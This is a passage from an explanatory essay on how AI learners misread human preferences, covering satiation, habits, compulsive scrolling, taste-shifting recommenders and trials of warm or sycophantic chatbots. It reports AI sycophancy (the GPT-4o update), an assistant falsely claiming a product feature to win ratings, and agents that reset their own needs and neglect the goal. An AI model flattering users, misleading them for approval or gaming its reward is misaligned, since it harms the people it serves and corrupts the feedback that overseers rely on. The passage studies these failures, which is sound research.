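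Suppose a listener has two songs and always plays the one she would enjoy more at that moment. For song A, b is 10, λ is 10 and γ is 0.5. Song B gives her a reward of 6 however often she hears it. She starts with A, which gives her 10. A's satiation rises to 0.5, so replaying it immediately would give her 5, and she plays B instead. Meanwhile A's satiation halves to 0.25 and its reward recovers to 7.5, so she goes back to it. She keeps alternating, and the reward she gets from A settles at 6.67. Its satiation is then 1/3 each time she returns to it, because each play adds 1 and the total halves twice before the next play.

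After 100 songs, a static learner would have 50 ratings of each. They would average about 6.8 for A and exactly 6 for B, so it would rank A first. If it then took over the playlist, it would play A every time. Her rating of A would halve with each play, from 6.67 to 3.33 to 1.67 and so on. Her ratings of ten songs would total about 13, compared with 63 when she chose for herself.

A learner that kept updating its averages would switch to B after nine plays of A in a row, when A's average dropped below 6. It would then stay with B permanently, because it would never collect another rating of A. The listener would lose a song she loves, and the learner's records would show that she prefers B.

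A learner that saw only her choices would score the songs equally, as the canteen's AI did with sausages and cheese, and might shuffle them at random. That would be worse for her than hearing only B, because a random shuffle often plays A twice or more in a row.

| What plays | Long-run rating of A | Long-run average per song |
|---|---|---|
| Only A | 0 | 0 |
| A or B at random | 5.00 | 5.50 |
| Only B | – | 6.00 |
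| A every second time | 6.67 | 6.33 |
| A every third time | 8.57 | 6.86 |

The last row shows that the listener's own choices weren't the best possible either. She would enjoy the session more if she played B once more before going back to A. Each play of A makes her next few plays of A less enjoyable, and she ignores this if she thinks only about the next song. An AI that imitated her perfectly would therefore also give her less enjoyment than she could have had.

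A greedy policy chooses whatever is best right now. Liu and colleagues prove that, in the version without noise, this policy is optimal when all the options have the same b, λ and γ, in which case it cycles through them. It is also optimal when nothing causes satiation. These results are convenient because people can't solve a large optimization problem every time they choose music. When the options differ, a greedy policy can do very badly. *A Taste for Variety* gives an example with one option worth 10 and another worth 1, where an option loses up to 90% of its value as its share of all past choices rises. The better option never looks worse, so a greedy person picks it every time, and its value falls to about 1. Picking it 55% of the time would give an average of about 3.

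### Estimating how fast someone satiates

Liu and colleagues' solution, a program called Explore-Estimate-Plan, starts by playing each option many times in a row. Without noise, song A would get ratings of 10, 5, 2.5 and 1.25, so its losses compared with the first play would be 0, 5, 7.5 and 8.75. Each loss after the first is 5 plus half the previous one. The program finds this pattern by fitting a straight line that predicts each loss from the one before. The line's slope of 0.5 is γ, and its intercept of 5 is λ × γ, so λ is 10. The first rating gives b.

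The program then works out the best sequence for the next few steps, plays it and plans again. In a simulation with five options and 30 steps, computing the best full sequence took 1,610 seconds. Planning up to 15 steps ahead took no more than 2 seconds and earned a similar total.

A real listener would find the exploration harder to accept. The program uses about T^(2/3) of its T plays for exploration. With 1,000 plays and five songs, that is about 100 plays, so she would hear each song about 20 times in a row before the program began choosing songs based on what she liked. Exploration takes up a smaller share of the plays as T grows, but she benefits from this only if she keeps listening.

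The model also assumes that enjoyment always recovers with time, but in a laboratory experiment, people who had heard a favourite chorus 20 times still enjoyed it less three weeks later. And it treats each option separately, though Liu and colleagues point out that someone who has eaten too much pizza at one restaurant will probably avoid the pizzeria down the road as well.

### When past use raises demand

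Habits have the opposite effect to satiation. The best-known model of habits is Gary Becker and Kevin Murphy's 1988 theory of rational addiction. In this theory, as *A Taste for Variety* describes it, a person maximizes her total future utility, and her utility at any time depends on her past consumption. In *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022) note that models of addictive substances include the effect of past use on how a person feels both when she consumes and when she abstains.

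A made-up example shows why this matters to a learner. Suppose a woman's feeling on a given day is 2 − 6s if she smokes and −10s if she doesn't, where s builds up and fades like the satiation of song A. Before her first cigarette, s is 0, so smoking gives her 2 and abstaining 0. After a few weeks of daily smoking, s is close to 1, so smoking gives her about −4 and abstaining about −10. The gap has grown from 2 to about 6, so if her choices follow the logistic formula, the chance that she smokes on a given day has risen from 88% to about 99.8%.

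The smoker now feels worse than before she started, whether or not she smokes. A static learner would infer that cigarettes had become much more valuable to her. It can't detect the decline in her wellbeing because her choices depend only on the difference between the two options, and both have got worse.

A short trial could also mislead the AI. If she stopped smoking, her feeling would be −10 on the first day, −5 on the second and −2.5 on the third. That adds up to −17.5, compared with −12 if she kept smoking, so the AI would advise her to carry on. By the fifth day, stopping would have been better overall.

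An AI learner could also err in the other direction, by undervaluing a good habit such as piano practice. A beginner might enjoy practice 4 out of 10 on the first day but 9 out of 10 once she plays daily. An AI that compared her first day of practice with a television programme worth 6 would recommend the programme.

The person in Becker and Murphy's theory foresees all of this, so she would weigh the later harms before smoking her first cigarette. If everyone planned like that, heavy use would be good evidence that people considered the habit worthwhile. But in the smartphone experiment, time limits reduced people's use, which suggests that many of them do not follow their own plans.

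### Going on after having had enough

Kleinberg and colleagues model a user who scrolls for longer than she wants to. They compare her to a party guest who has eaten nearly a whole bowl of crisps. The host might refill the bowl, thinking she loves them, when she was hoping he would take it away. In their model, the platform's only goal is to make its users happy, not to earn advertising money, but it can observe only how long they stay.

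Kleinberg and colleagues model a user with an impulsive side, "system 1", and a deliberate side, "system 2", whose preferences they treat as her real ones. After each item, the deliberate side still wants more with probability q, so on average she wants 1/(1 − q) items, or 10 if q is 0.9. But each item also has a probability p of triggering an impulse to see the next one, and when it does, she goes on without considering whether to stop. Kleinberg and colleagues call p the content's moreishness.

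Once she has had enough, the chance that she sees at least one unwanted item is p. The chance that she sees at least two is p², because two items in a row must trigger the impulse. Adding up these chances gives the average number of unwanted items:

p + p² + p³ + … = p / (1 − p)

She sees an average of one unwanted item when p is 0.5 and nine when p is 0.9. The number rises steeply as p approaches 1, so a small increase in the moreishness of very moreish content can add a lot of wasted time.

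Suppose each wanted item is worth 2 to her, each unwanted item is worth 0, and the time either takes would be worth 1 if she spent it on something else. She then gains 1 from each wanted item and loses 1 from each unwanted one. The table shows what happens if q stays at 0.9 while the platform makes its content more moreish.

| p | Wanted items | Unwanted items | Session length | Net benefit to the user |
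|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 10 | 1 | 11 | 9 |
| 0.8 | 10 | 4 | 14 | 6 |
| 0.9 | 10 | 9 | 19 | 1 |
| 0.92 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

At 0.92 she would see 11.5 unwanted items, which would outweigh the benefit of the 10 wanted ones, so she would stop opening the app. The platform would record longer sessions after every change until she suddenly left. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that if only p varies, sessions are longest at the value where the user gains nothing.

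This depends on the user knowing how long she will stay. In the smartphone experiment, people were partly unaware of their self-control problems. A user who expected to see two unwanted items and saw twelve might keep coming back even though the visits left her worse off. The platform then wouldn't see her leave, so it would have no warning that something was wrong.

Better content also makes sessions longer. If the platform left p at 0 and made its content so interesting that she wanted 19 items, she would stay for 19 items and gain 19. When p and q are both 0.9, she also stays for 19 items on average, but gains only 1. The platform can't distinguish these cases by session length.

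Reducing p to zero isn't always best, because the features that make content moreish may also make it enjoyable. Suppose the value of a wanted item rises from 2 to 3 as p rises from 0 to 1. The user then benefits most when p is about 0.68, where she sees about two unwanted items per session. A platform that maximized session length would raise p to 0.95, where she sees nearly 20 unwanted items and gains nothing.

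Longer sessions can be a bad sign even when viewers aren't acting on impulse. A viewer who wants to fix a tap might need ten rambling videos to learn what one clear video could have taught her. She chose to watch all ten, but she would have been better off with the clear one.

#### What else the platform could measure

Kleinberg and colleagues suggest several kinds of data that could help, including surveys of users after sessions of different lengths. In their model, if q is larger than p, people are happier after longer sessions, at least once sessions are long enough, because a very long session probably means that the user stayed interested. If p is larger, satisfaction falls with length, because a very long session probably means that she couldn't stop.

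The platform could also insert breaks. Users who still want more will carry on after a break, while those who have had enough will leave, so if many people leave, the content is probably moreish. If autoplay increases the viewing of celebrity gossip much more than the viewing of science lessons, the gossip is probably more moreish. Another warning would be if sessions got longer while fewer people opened the app.

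Each option on a menu is another chance to trigger an impulse, so letting users choose from one may not return control to their deliberate side. If each thumbnail has a 20% chance of triggering an impulse, the chance that at least one does is 67% with five thumbnails (1 − 0.8⁵) and 89% with ten. The number of options that keeps people longest is therefore often higher than the number that serves them best, although Kleinberg and colleagues also found a case where it was lower.

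Nobody has used the model's equations to measure p on a real platform. The model assumes p stays constant throughout a session, which may not hold if people also tire of the impulse. The main version also makes interest end suddenly. In an alternative closer to satiation, each item is worth a fixed fraction of the one before, and the user behaves in much the same way.

### Tastes that follow the recommendations

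The user in that model has fixed tastes, whereas Curmei and colleagues simulated users whose tastes change in response to what a recommender shows them. They represented each user's tastes and each piece of content as a point in a space, where two kinds of sports video might be close together.

In the model of mere exposure, the user's tastes move a fixed fraction of the way towards each item she sees. If the fraction is a tenth, ten sports videos in a row move her tastes about 65% of the way towards sport (1 − 0.9¹⁰). A recommender that always showed the item with the highest predicted rating ended up showing the same item repeatedly, while her tastes moved towards it. Someone who evaluated the recommender by her ratings would conclude that it had identified her tastes very well, even though it had partly created those tastes.

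Their model of hedonic adaptation moved the user's tastes back towards a personal baseline at every step, regardless of what she saw. It models changing tastes rather than fading feelings, so it can't show how someone adapts to a higher income. When they combined it with mere exposure, the user's tastes still moved, but stayed closer to the baseline.

Curmei and colleagues also simulated users who came to like content that was better than they expected and dislike content that was worse. These users' ratings swung up and down. A user who kept getting her favourite item came to expect it, a slight disappointment made her dislike it, and she eventually lost interest in everything for a while. The researchers know of no psychological evidence for such swings, which may come from a flaw in the equations.

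Their most important result concerns how companies evaluate recommenders. Two common measures are engagement, which they calculated as the average rating, and the diversity of what people consume. If tastes are fixed, the best trade-off between the two comes from choosing items at random, with items more likely to be chosen the higher their predicted rating.

Curmei and colleagues compared the standard method with a recommender that showed only items in the direction the user's tastes had just moved. This kept moving her tastes in the same direction, so she passed through many kinds of content and liked each as she reached it. This recommender did worse than the standard method when tastes were fixed, but better on both engagement and diversity when exposure shifted them.

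A company that tracked only those two measures would therefore choose the recommender that deliberately changed people's tastes. Whether that is wrong is a moral question, but the company would have no reason to ask it based on those measures. The simulations used invented users, and Curmei and colleagues do not claim that their equations fit real ones. The result still shows that a recommender can score well on both measures while steering people's tastes.

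### Separating values from biases

All these learners use too simple a model of how people's choices relate to their values, so a natural solution is to give them a more realistic one. The program in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015) does this. It compares many hypothetical people who differ in their preferences, beliefs, impatience and tendency to act at random. It calculates how likely each would be to behave as the real person did, and gives more weight to those more likely to have done so.

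"Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents" tests its model on someone choosing lunch in a simulated town with a vegetarian café and two branches of a donut shop. In one case, she takes a long route to the café that avoids the donut shops. The detour makes sense if she wants to eat at the café but knows she would give in if she walked past the donuts, whereas she would have no reason to take it if she simply preferred the café.

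The program then received a record of three lunches, in which the same person ate donuts twice and took the detour to the café once. A learner that ignored temptation would conclude that she preferred donuts and that the café visit was random. The program assigned a probability of 0.59 to her preferring the café. Of 50 people who saw the same three lunches, 54% also thought she preferred it. That is too few people to distinguish 54% from an even split, but the result suggests that people don't simply count how often someone chooses each thing.

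The answer depends on what the program assumes in advance. When Evans and colleagues had it assume from the start that random behaviour was less likely, the probability that she preferred the café rose above 0.59. The program also can't find an explanation that its designers left out. In another experiment, participants saw someone go to the café twice and then, the next time, stop for donuts on the way. They rated temptation as the most plausible explanation, but another explanation offered was that the person wanted a change. The program considers only people who never tire of a food, so it would have to attribute satiation to something else, such as weak willpower.

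#### What behaviour can't reveal

*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) proves that no program, however good and however much data it has, can work out both a person's values and her biases from her behaviour alone. The paper divides a person into a reward function, which contains her values, and a planner, which turns those values into behaviour and contains all her biases. Any reward function is compatible with any behaviour, because there is always a possible planner that ignores the reward function and produces that behaviour anyway.

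Suppose a woman watches short videos until one o'clock every night. She might value exactly that and be perfectly rational, she might hate it and always do what she values least, or she might value nothing and just be following a script. These explanations imply very different ways of helping her, but they predict the same behaviour in every situation. Watching her for longer wouldn't help the AI choose between them, because the proof applies even if the AI already knows what she would do in any circumstances.

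Looking for a simpler explanation would not rule out these absurd ones. Armstrong and Mindermann show that they are among the simplest, if simplicity means the length of the shortest computer program that can describe something. Each needs little more than a description of what the woman does, while a sensible explanation also needs a description of her biases and how strong they are in each situation. Simplicity also can't distinguish an explanation from one in which she has the opposite values and pursues them in the opposite way. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that the sensible explanation is more complex, but do not prove it.

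They conclude that an AI needs assumptions about what people value or what counts as a mistake, which they call normative assumptions, and that it can't get these from observation. People make such assumptions about each other all the time. If the woman set a time limit on her phone, most of her friends would take it as a sign that she wanted to watch less. Their inference is reasonable, but her behaviour doesn't prove it. Kleinberg and colleagues make a similar assumption when they treat the deliberate side's preferences as the real ones.

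Asking people how they feel doesn't avoid the problem, because giving a rating is also behaviour. To learn from a rating of 7, the AI has to assume that the person is trying to report her feelings and knows what they are. Armstrong and Mindermann also point out that people's judgements of their own values can change with something as trivial as the order of the questions.

*Uncertain Decisions Facilitate Better Preference Learning* (2021) studies people who make yes-or-no decisions without knowing all the facts. It shows that, under suitable assumptions, a learner can identify exactly how they weigh one kind of error against the other, even if their decisions are not optimal. For example, a doctor who treats patients whenever the chance of disease is above 20% acts as if missing a case were four times as bad as treating someone needlessly. A learner could discover this only by seeing uncertain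 cases, because if every patient had either a 2% or a 98% chance of disease, a doctor with a threshold of 60% would make the same decisions.

This doesn't contradict Armstrong and Mindermann, because the learner assumes that the decisions reflect a trade-off between two kinds of error. The assumptions needed for satiation are similarly modest. If a learner assumes that a listener's ratings track her enjoyment and that satiation follows Liu and colleagues' equations, it can work out from a few ratings of song A how quickly she tires of it. The assumptions needed to decide whether she really wants to watch videos at one in the morning are much more open to dispute.

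### Giving the AI a reward that satiates

A separate idea is to make the AI's own reward satiate. Some researchers hope that an AI that can get enough reward will have less reason to take extreme actions to get more. This wouldn't help it infer what people value, but it might limit the damage from a wrong inference. For example, an AI that mistakenly believed people wanted paper clips might stop after making a boxful.

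Metoyer tested part of this idea in November 2026, in the experiment where agents had to find a key, unlock a door and reach a goal. The agents had three needs: to see new views, to pick things up and to open doors. Each need started at 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1 and, in most versions, grew slightly at every step. An agent's drive was the sum of the squares of its needs, so it started at 3 × 0.5² = 0.75. The agent received a reward whenever its drive fell and a penalty whenever it rose.

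Over a whole attempt, the rises and falls in drive cancel out, so the total reward from them is the starting drive minus the final drive. An agent that gave up on the goal could therefore earn at most 0.75. Reaching the goal added up to 1, depending on how quickly the agent got there. In the versions with a reset action, the best solutions earned at least 1.46 on each of the 200 layouts Metoyer checked.

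Even so, almost none of the agents that could reset their own needs learned to reach the goal. They picked up the key in most attempts but opened the door in only about one in six. Their needs stayed low, and they collected 93 to 96% of the maximum reward available from them. In one version of the task, all 20 agents succeeded with the satiating reward and no reset action, and 11 of 20 succeeded with no satiating reward. With both the reward and the reset action, only 1 of 20 succeeded, so agents that could trigger the satisfaction signal themselves did worse than agents without one.

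The agents' behaviour was close to random, and in two of the four main versions they used the reset action less often than chance, so it would be misleading to say they became addicted to it. Metoyer suggests that an agent acting at random would press the reset about 91 times in a full-length attempt, which would keep its needs low without any skill. The frequent small rewards for resetting might then drown out the rare reward for reaching the goal. Metoyer did not test this explanation.

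Needs that grow back also caused problems when there was no reset action. When they grew by 1/160 at each step, none of the 20 agents got stuck in a loop. When they grew by 1/30, 18 of the 20 ended up relieving the same need over and over, typically by picking up the key and dropping it. This was a poor strategy because their other needs stayed high. In a second task, the agents repeated themselves early in training but almost all of them stopped, so the problem depends on the task as well as the reward.

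The experiments used small grid worlds and a single learning algorithm, so they don't rule out satiating rewards for more capable systems. The penalty of 0.1 for each reset solved the problem, but a penalty of 0.01 hardly helped, and only 3 of 20 agents succeeded. Metoyer could set a penalty because the reset was a known action. The designers of a real system would first have to find out how the system could satisfy itself.

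## Field trials of recommenders and AI assistants

Simulated listeners tire of a song because the simulation's equations make them. Liu Leqi, first author of the paper on rebounding bandits, later ran a study with real readers. *A Field Test of Bandit Algorithms for Recommendations* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2023) tested whether people's enjoyment of each kind of item stays fixed while they receive recommendations, as standard bandit methods assume.

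### Fifty comics in half an hour

The researchers hired people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, to read 50 comics in under half an hour and rate each from 1 to 9. The comics came from five series in different genres, such as family humour and political cartoons. Of the 316 people who finished and passed the attention checks, 40 read the genres in rotation, while 38 read all ten comics from one series before starting the next. The rest chose genres or got recommendations from an algorithm. The first two groups read the same 50 comics, so their average ratings should have matched if enjoyment didn't depend on what people had just read.

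Rotation raised the average rating by 0.57 points for liberal political cartoons, 0.45 for conservative ones and 0.29 for the family series. In the other two genres the difference was small enough to be due to chance. Liu and colleagues conclude that preferences can change within half an hour, and that a recommender should allow for this.

Across all 50 comics, the average rating was only 0.3 points higher with rotation. People's average ratings had a standard deviation of about one point, so a 0.3-point difference between two groups of 40 could easily be due to chance. The confidence intervals for the separate genres are also too narrow, because they were calculated as if each person's ten ratings of a genre came from ten different people.

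Occasional and daily comic readers differed more clearly. Occasional readers rated every genre higher under rotation than in blocks, by 0.55 to 1.48 points, and the gap tended to widen during the session, which is consistent with blocks of similar comics boring them. Daily readers gave lower ratings under rotation, by 0.39 to 0.69 points, but that gap stayed fairly steady, so the 16 who got blocks may simply have been more generous raters than the 17 who got rotation. An AI that learned only the average effect would add a little variety for everyone, which is probably too little for occasional readers and might not suit daily readers at all.

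### Setting a chatbot's warmth

In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) report a four-week randomized trial of "relationship-seeking" chatbots with 2,028 British adults. These chatbots joke, claim to have feelings and experiences, and show an interest in getting closer to the user.

To control how strongly a chatbot did this, they changed its internal calculations. A language model turns text into long lists of numbers, called activations, and passes them through a series of layers. A steering vector is another list of the same length that researchers add to the activations at one layer:

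steered activations = original activations + λ × steering vector

Kirk and colleagues trained their vector on about 16,000 pairs of replies, one warm and one cold. They adjusted it until adding it made the warm replies more likely and subtracting it made the cold ones more likely. In the trial, λ was −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 or 1. The chatbot behaved as usual at 0 and was warmest at 1.

Telling a chatbot to be warm or cold would have been easier than steering it, but users can override such an instruction. In a test with simulated users who asked for a different style halfway through the conversation, chatbots with written instructions shifted by about 4 points on a 10-point scale of warmth, while strongly steered ones shifted by less than 0.25.

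Participants talked to their chatbot for five to ten minutes every weekday. The researchers randomly assigned each participant a value of λ, and assigned half to discuss personal matters and half to discuss British politics. Some chatbots had a memory of earlier conversations, but this made little difference to the results.

### A shrinking lead

After each conversation, people rated from 0 to 100 how engaging, likeable and helpful the chatbot was. The table compares the two warmer settings with the two colder ones.

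| Measure, from 0 to 100 | Average lead of the warmer chatbots | Change during the month |
|---|---|---|
| How engaging the chatbot was | 7.4 | Lead fell from 11 to 4 |
| How helpful it was | 0.2 (could be chance) | No clear change in the lead |
| Feeling understood by it | 10.3 | Lead shrank |
| Sadness when the week's conversations ended | 6.0 | Lead grew |
| Likelihood of seeking AI companionship in future | 5.8 | Asked only before and after |

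Engagingness ratings fell by 0.17 points per session for the warmer chatbots and rose by 0.19 for the colder ones. From the first session to the twentieth, the gap therefore narrowed by 0.36 × 19 = 6.8 points, with slightly more than half of this coming from the colder chatbots' rising ratings. So satiation explains only part of the change, and the rest resembles the mere-exposure effect.

People found the chatbots most appealing at a warmth setting of 0.5 and liked them less at 1. Kirk and colleagues also scored the warmth of 100 commercial models released between 2023 and 2025. The typical 2025 model was about as warm as their chatbot at 0.28.

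Among people who discussed personal matters, the warmer chatbots also improved mood by 2.5 points more per conversation than the colder ones, but this benefit shrank over the month. By the end, they had not improved emotional or social health more than the colder ones. The difference in emotional health, scored mainly from questions about depression, anxiety and general wellbeing, was 0.00 standard deviations (95% confidence interval −0.05 to 0.05). The difference in social health, which covers loneliness and contact with other people, was 0.04 (−0.02 to 0.10).

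These results compare one chatbot with another, so they don't show that talking to a chatbot is useless. People who discussed personal matters finished with slightly worse emotional health than those who discussed politics, by 0.06 standard deviations. That could mean the personal conversations did harm or the political ones did some good.

### Wanting the AI more while liking it less

Kirk and colleagues also looked for people whose wanting and liking had diverged, as they can in addiction. They measured liking by ratings of how engaging and likeable the chatbot was, and wanting by how sad people felt each week that their conversations were over. They then sorted people by whether each measure had risen or fallen over the month.

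| | Liked the AI more | Liked the AI less |
|---|---|---|
| Wanted the AI more | 45.2% | 23.0% |
| Wanted the AI less | 13.8% | 18.1% |

The researchers describe the 23.0% who wanted the AI more while liking it less as showing signals of dependency. Since 68% wanted the AI more and 41% liked it less, about 28% (0.68 × 0.41) would have done both if wanting and liking were unrelated. The actual share was lower, so wanting and liking still tended to move together, as they did in the laboratory experiments on touch and food. The grouping also counts any rise or fall, however small.

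Sadness about an ending is also an imperfect measure of wanting. Most of the increase in sadness came in the last week, when participants were about to lose access to the chatbot. Someone can be sorry to finish an evening course without having wanted each class more than the one before.

The comparison between randomly assigned groups is better evidence, because everyone faced the same ending. Kirk and colleagues estimate that giving people a warmer chatbot instead of a colder one raises the share who want it more while liking it less by about 4 percentage points, or one extra person in every 23. The share was about 9 points higher among people who discussed personal matters with a warmer chatbot than among people who discussed politics with a colder one.

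At the end, the researchers let people say goodbye to their chatbot, which took extra time and earned them nothing. 44% did so, but overall people were not significantly more likely to say goodbye to the warmer chatbots than to the colder ones. An AI that treated goodbyes as a sign of attachment would therefore learn less from them than from people's reports of how they felt.

### One conversation or a month of them

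Another 1,506 people from the same recruitment pool had a single session with a chatbot and answered more questions about a month later. The chatbot's warmth made no detectable difference to whether they expected to seek AI companionship. Among people who used a chatbot regularly for a month, warmth raised that expectation by 5.8 points. The odds that someone said goodbye were twice as high after a month of regular use as after one session.

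Each study randomly assigned people to chatbots of differing warmth, so both comparisons of warm and cold are sound. But the doubled odds are only suggestive, because people were not randomly assigned to one study or the other. If those in the longer study were already keener on chatbots, they might have said goodbye more often even after a single session.

The choice of model also limits the results. Steering requires access to a model's internal numbers, so Kirk and colleagues used Llama-3.1-70B, which anyone can download. They describe it as several orders of magnitude smaller than the leading systems. A more capable assistant might stay interesting for longer because it tells better jokes, or it might create stronger attachments. Steering towards warmth also made the model more sycophantic (more inclined to flatter and agree), so people may have been responding to both the warmth and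 the sycophancy.

The researchers paid participants by the hour, with bonuses for completing each week, so people had a reason to keep talking to a chatbot that bored them. Attendance stayed steady while ratings fell, and an AI that learned from attendance would not have detected the fall. If the users had been unpaid, as a company's might be, some might have left.

### Other trials and a year of companionship

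Flattery may not wear off the way warmth does. Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, followed 1,364 Americans for three weeks. Some discussed personal matters every other day with an AI that affirmed their views, while others had a neutral one, one that challenged them or no AI. People with the sycophantic AI felt more understood as time went on, though other ratings of the sessions, such as mood, stayed flat or fell slightly. In Kirk and colleagues' trial, by contrast, feeling understood declined with every kind of chatbot.

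The sycophantic AI also seems to have made people less satisfied with their real-world social interactions. They rated their satisfaction at 5.51 out of 7, compared with 5.70 for people with the neutral AI, although both groups spent about the same amount of time with others. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that effortless understanding from an AI raises the standard people apply to friends and family. Easterlin similarly explained why growth does not make countries happier by arguing that people's standards rise with their incomes. The difference in satisfaction is small and comes from an exploratory measure, but it could not have been found from ratings of the AI alone.

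People's choices would not have revealed it either. In a separate study, 500 people had short conversations with all three AIs, and 54.6% picked the sycophantic one as the AI they would most want to continue with, so a reward model trained on those choices would learn to favor sycophancy.

Other trials from 2026 were no longer than Kirk and colleagues' and had mixed results. *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (2026) reports that, over 28 days of daily ChatGPT conversations, emotional support from AI shifted people's preferences even when they hadn't chosen it. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) describes a trial in which 183 people either chatted with an AI companion or played word games every day for three weeks. The companion had no overall effect on loneliness or relationships, and four weeks after the trial, the word games were more habit-forming.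 Returning to something every day therefore doesn't prove an unusual attachment to it.

In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (2026), researchers paid 625 regular ChatGPT users to give up AI for either one day or two weeks. Those who gave it up for two weeks became less lonely and spent more time with others, even though few of the users' conversations with ChatGPT had been about relationships or personal reflection. Perhaps they had been asking ChatGPT questions they would otherwise have asked a colleague, such as how to fix a spreadsheet. As with the Facebook users who deactivated their accounts, nothing in their daily use indicated that they might be better off with less.

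A longer study, *Living with AI Companions* (2026), did not use random assignment. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI, a service where people talk to invented characters, and reached 439 of them again after about a year. A quarter of those 439 had stopped using it. Among the rest, the number whose descriptions of the relationship included companionship rose from 173 to 217, so their interest had not simply worn off.

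People who were still heavily engaged after a year had lower wellbeing, and Zhang and colleagues found that less time with other people statistically explained most of the link. However, they measured later use, social contact and wellbeing in the same survey. A man who lost touch with his friends during the year might have become unhappy and then turned to a chatbot. The study adjusted for wellbeing at the start, but that can't rule out a later change like this. The estimated effect is also small. Users who were one standard deviation more engaged at the start had wellbeing about 0.02 to 0.03 standard deviations lower a year later through their continued use.

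### Training on first impressions

Developers usually train chatbots on preferences people express during a single interaction, which is when the warmer chatbots had their largest lead. Kirk and colleagues infer that these preferences systematically overstate people's long-run approval of relationship-seeking behaviour.

Their data support this, but a later rating would still have favoured the warmer chatbots by 4 points. The timing of the rating matters most when a developer has to trade warmth against something else. Suppose a colder assistant could be made more accurate, and this added 6 points to its engagingness rating in every session. The warmer assistant would still rate 5 points higher in the first session, but 2 points lower in the twentieth. Its total rating over those four weeks would be higher. If the 2-point gap then persisted, the colder assistant's total would overtake it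 before the end of the second month.

OpenAI has described a case in which feedback on individual replies helped make a product worse. In April 2025 it updated GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, and began withdrawing the update three days after completing the release. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions.

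The update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of replies. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. For example, suppose a frank reply scores 0.8 on the main signal and 0.6 on the thumbs ratings, while a flattering reply scores 0.6 and 0.9. The frank reply ranks first on the main signal alone, but if the two signals count equally, the flattering reply ranks first by 1.5 to 1.4.

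OpenAI's tests before the release did not prevent it. Automated evaluations generally looked good, and a small group of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI gave more weight to the users' reactions and later called this the wrong decision. OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy at the time.

In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and had not fully considered how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time. OpenAI acted within days, so this doesn't show that users had grown tired of the flattery. Encouraging someone to make an impulsive decision can harm them even if they never tire of the encouragement. The thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings were a poor guide because people gave them before living with the consequences of a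 reply.

OpenAI promised to give long-term satisfaction much more weight, but did not explain how it would measure this. In its longer account, it said it would add tests for sycophancy to its pre-release checks and would block a launch over behaviour problems even when user tests looked good.

### Asking after the outcome

One remedy is to ask people for feedback after they have seen what an AI's advice led to. *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) tested this with a shopping assistant. Suppose a customer needs a television with 8K resolution, and the assistant falsely says that a cheap model has it. She is delighted and gives the advice five stars, but if she rated it only after the television arrived, she would give it one.

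The researchers distinguish two ways to value a conversation. Its *foresight* value is how well the customer expects things to turn out, given what she believes when the conversation ends, so the assistant can raise it by misleading her. Its *hindsight* value depends on what happens when she acts on the advice.

Waiting for real purchases would be slow, so Liang and colleagues simulated them. A language model played the customer and decided what to buy. The simulated customer gave feedback only after the simulation showed whether the product met her needs, and the researchers used that feedback to train the assistant. Even in an imperfect simulation, the assistant gains nothing by making overly positive claims, as long as those claims can't affect the simulated outcome.

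They scored each decision by a measure they call true utility. It is 0 if the customer buys nothing and −1 if she buys a product that doesn't meet her requirement. If the product does meet it, the score is the price of the cheapest suitable product divided by what she paid. A customer who pays $1,000 when the cheapest suitable television costs $800 scores 0.8.

Liang and colleagues then tested two trained assistants on 200 people, who rated the advice from 1 to 5 before and after learning whether their purchase met the requirement.

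| | Trained on immediate feedback | Trained on hindsight feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before the outcome | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Share of buyers who regretted the purchase | 64% | 23% |

A developer who looked only at the first row would have no reason to prefer the second assistant, because people were equally pleased with both until they found out what they had bought.

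This is strong evidence that hindsight can expose false claims, but the experiment didn't test whether it can correct for satiation or adaptation. Participants learned a fact about a product almost immediately. To predict that a customer will stop noticing her new television after three months, the simulation would need an accurate model of how she adapts. If the simulation were trained on people's predictions, it could reproduce their forecasting errors, and the assistant would learn from those errors even though it couldn't exploit them.

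A developer could instead wait and ask real users. That would have captured the fall in Kirk and colleagues' engagingness ratings, but each answer would take a month and cover dozens of conversations, so the developer would have to work out which replies had influenced it. Users might also have changed during that month, so a good rating could mean that the assistant had served them well or that they had got used to it.

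### Preferences that change between conversations

An assistant that talks to someone for months also has to notice when their preferences change. *HorizonBench* (Li, Paranjape and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 360 simulated users, each with about six months of conversations. In one example, a user likes philosophical discussions in which the assistant answers with questions, but starts to prefer direct advice after she becomes a chief executive. When she mentions the new job, she doesn't state the new preference, so the assistant has to infer it.

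The test has 4,245 questions, and the AI chooses from five possible replies to each. When a preference has changed, one of the wrong replies usually fits the old preference. Claude Opus 4.5, the best of the 25 models in the main comparison, chose correctly 52.8% of the time, and ten models scored below 20%, the rate expected from random guessing. Scores below chance are possible because the researchers had removed any question that at least one of five models could answer without seeing the conversations. Some of those five models were also in the comparison.

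When they answered wrongly, all 25 models chose the outdated reply slightly more often than chance. It made up 29% of their errors on average, compared with the 25% expected if errors were spread evenly. Accuracy was only 2.7 percentage points lower for preferences that had changed than for those that had not. The models had more trouble identifying users' preferences in general than keeping up with changes in them.

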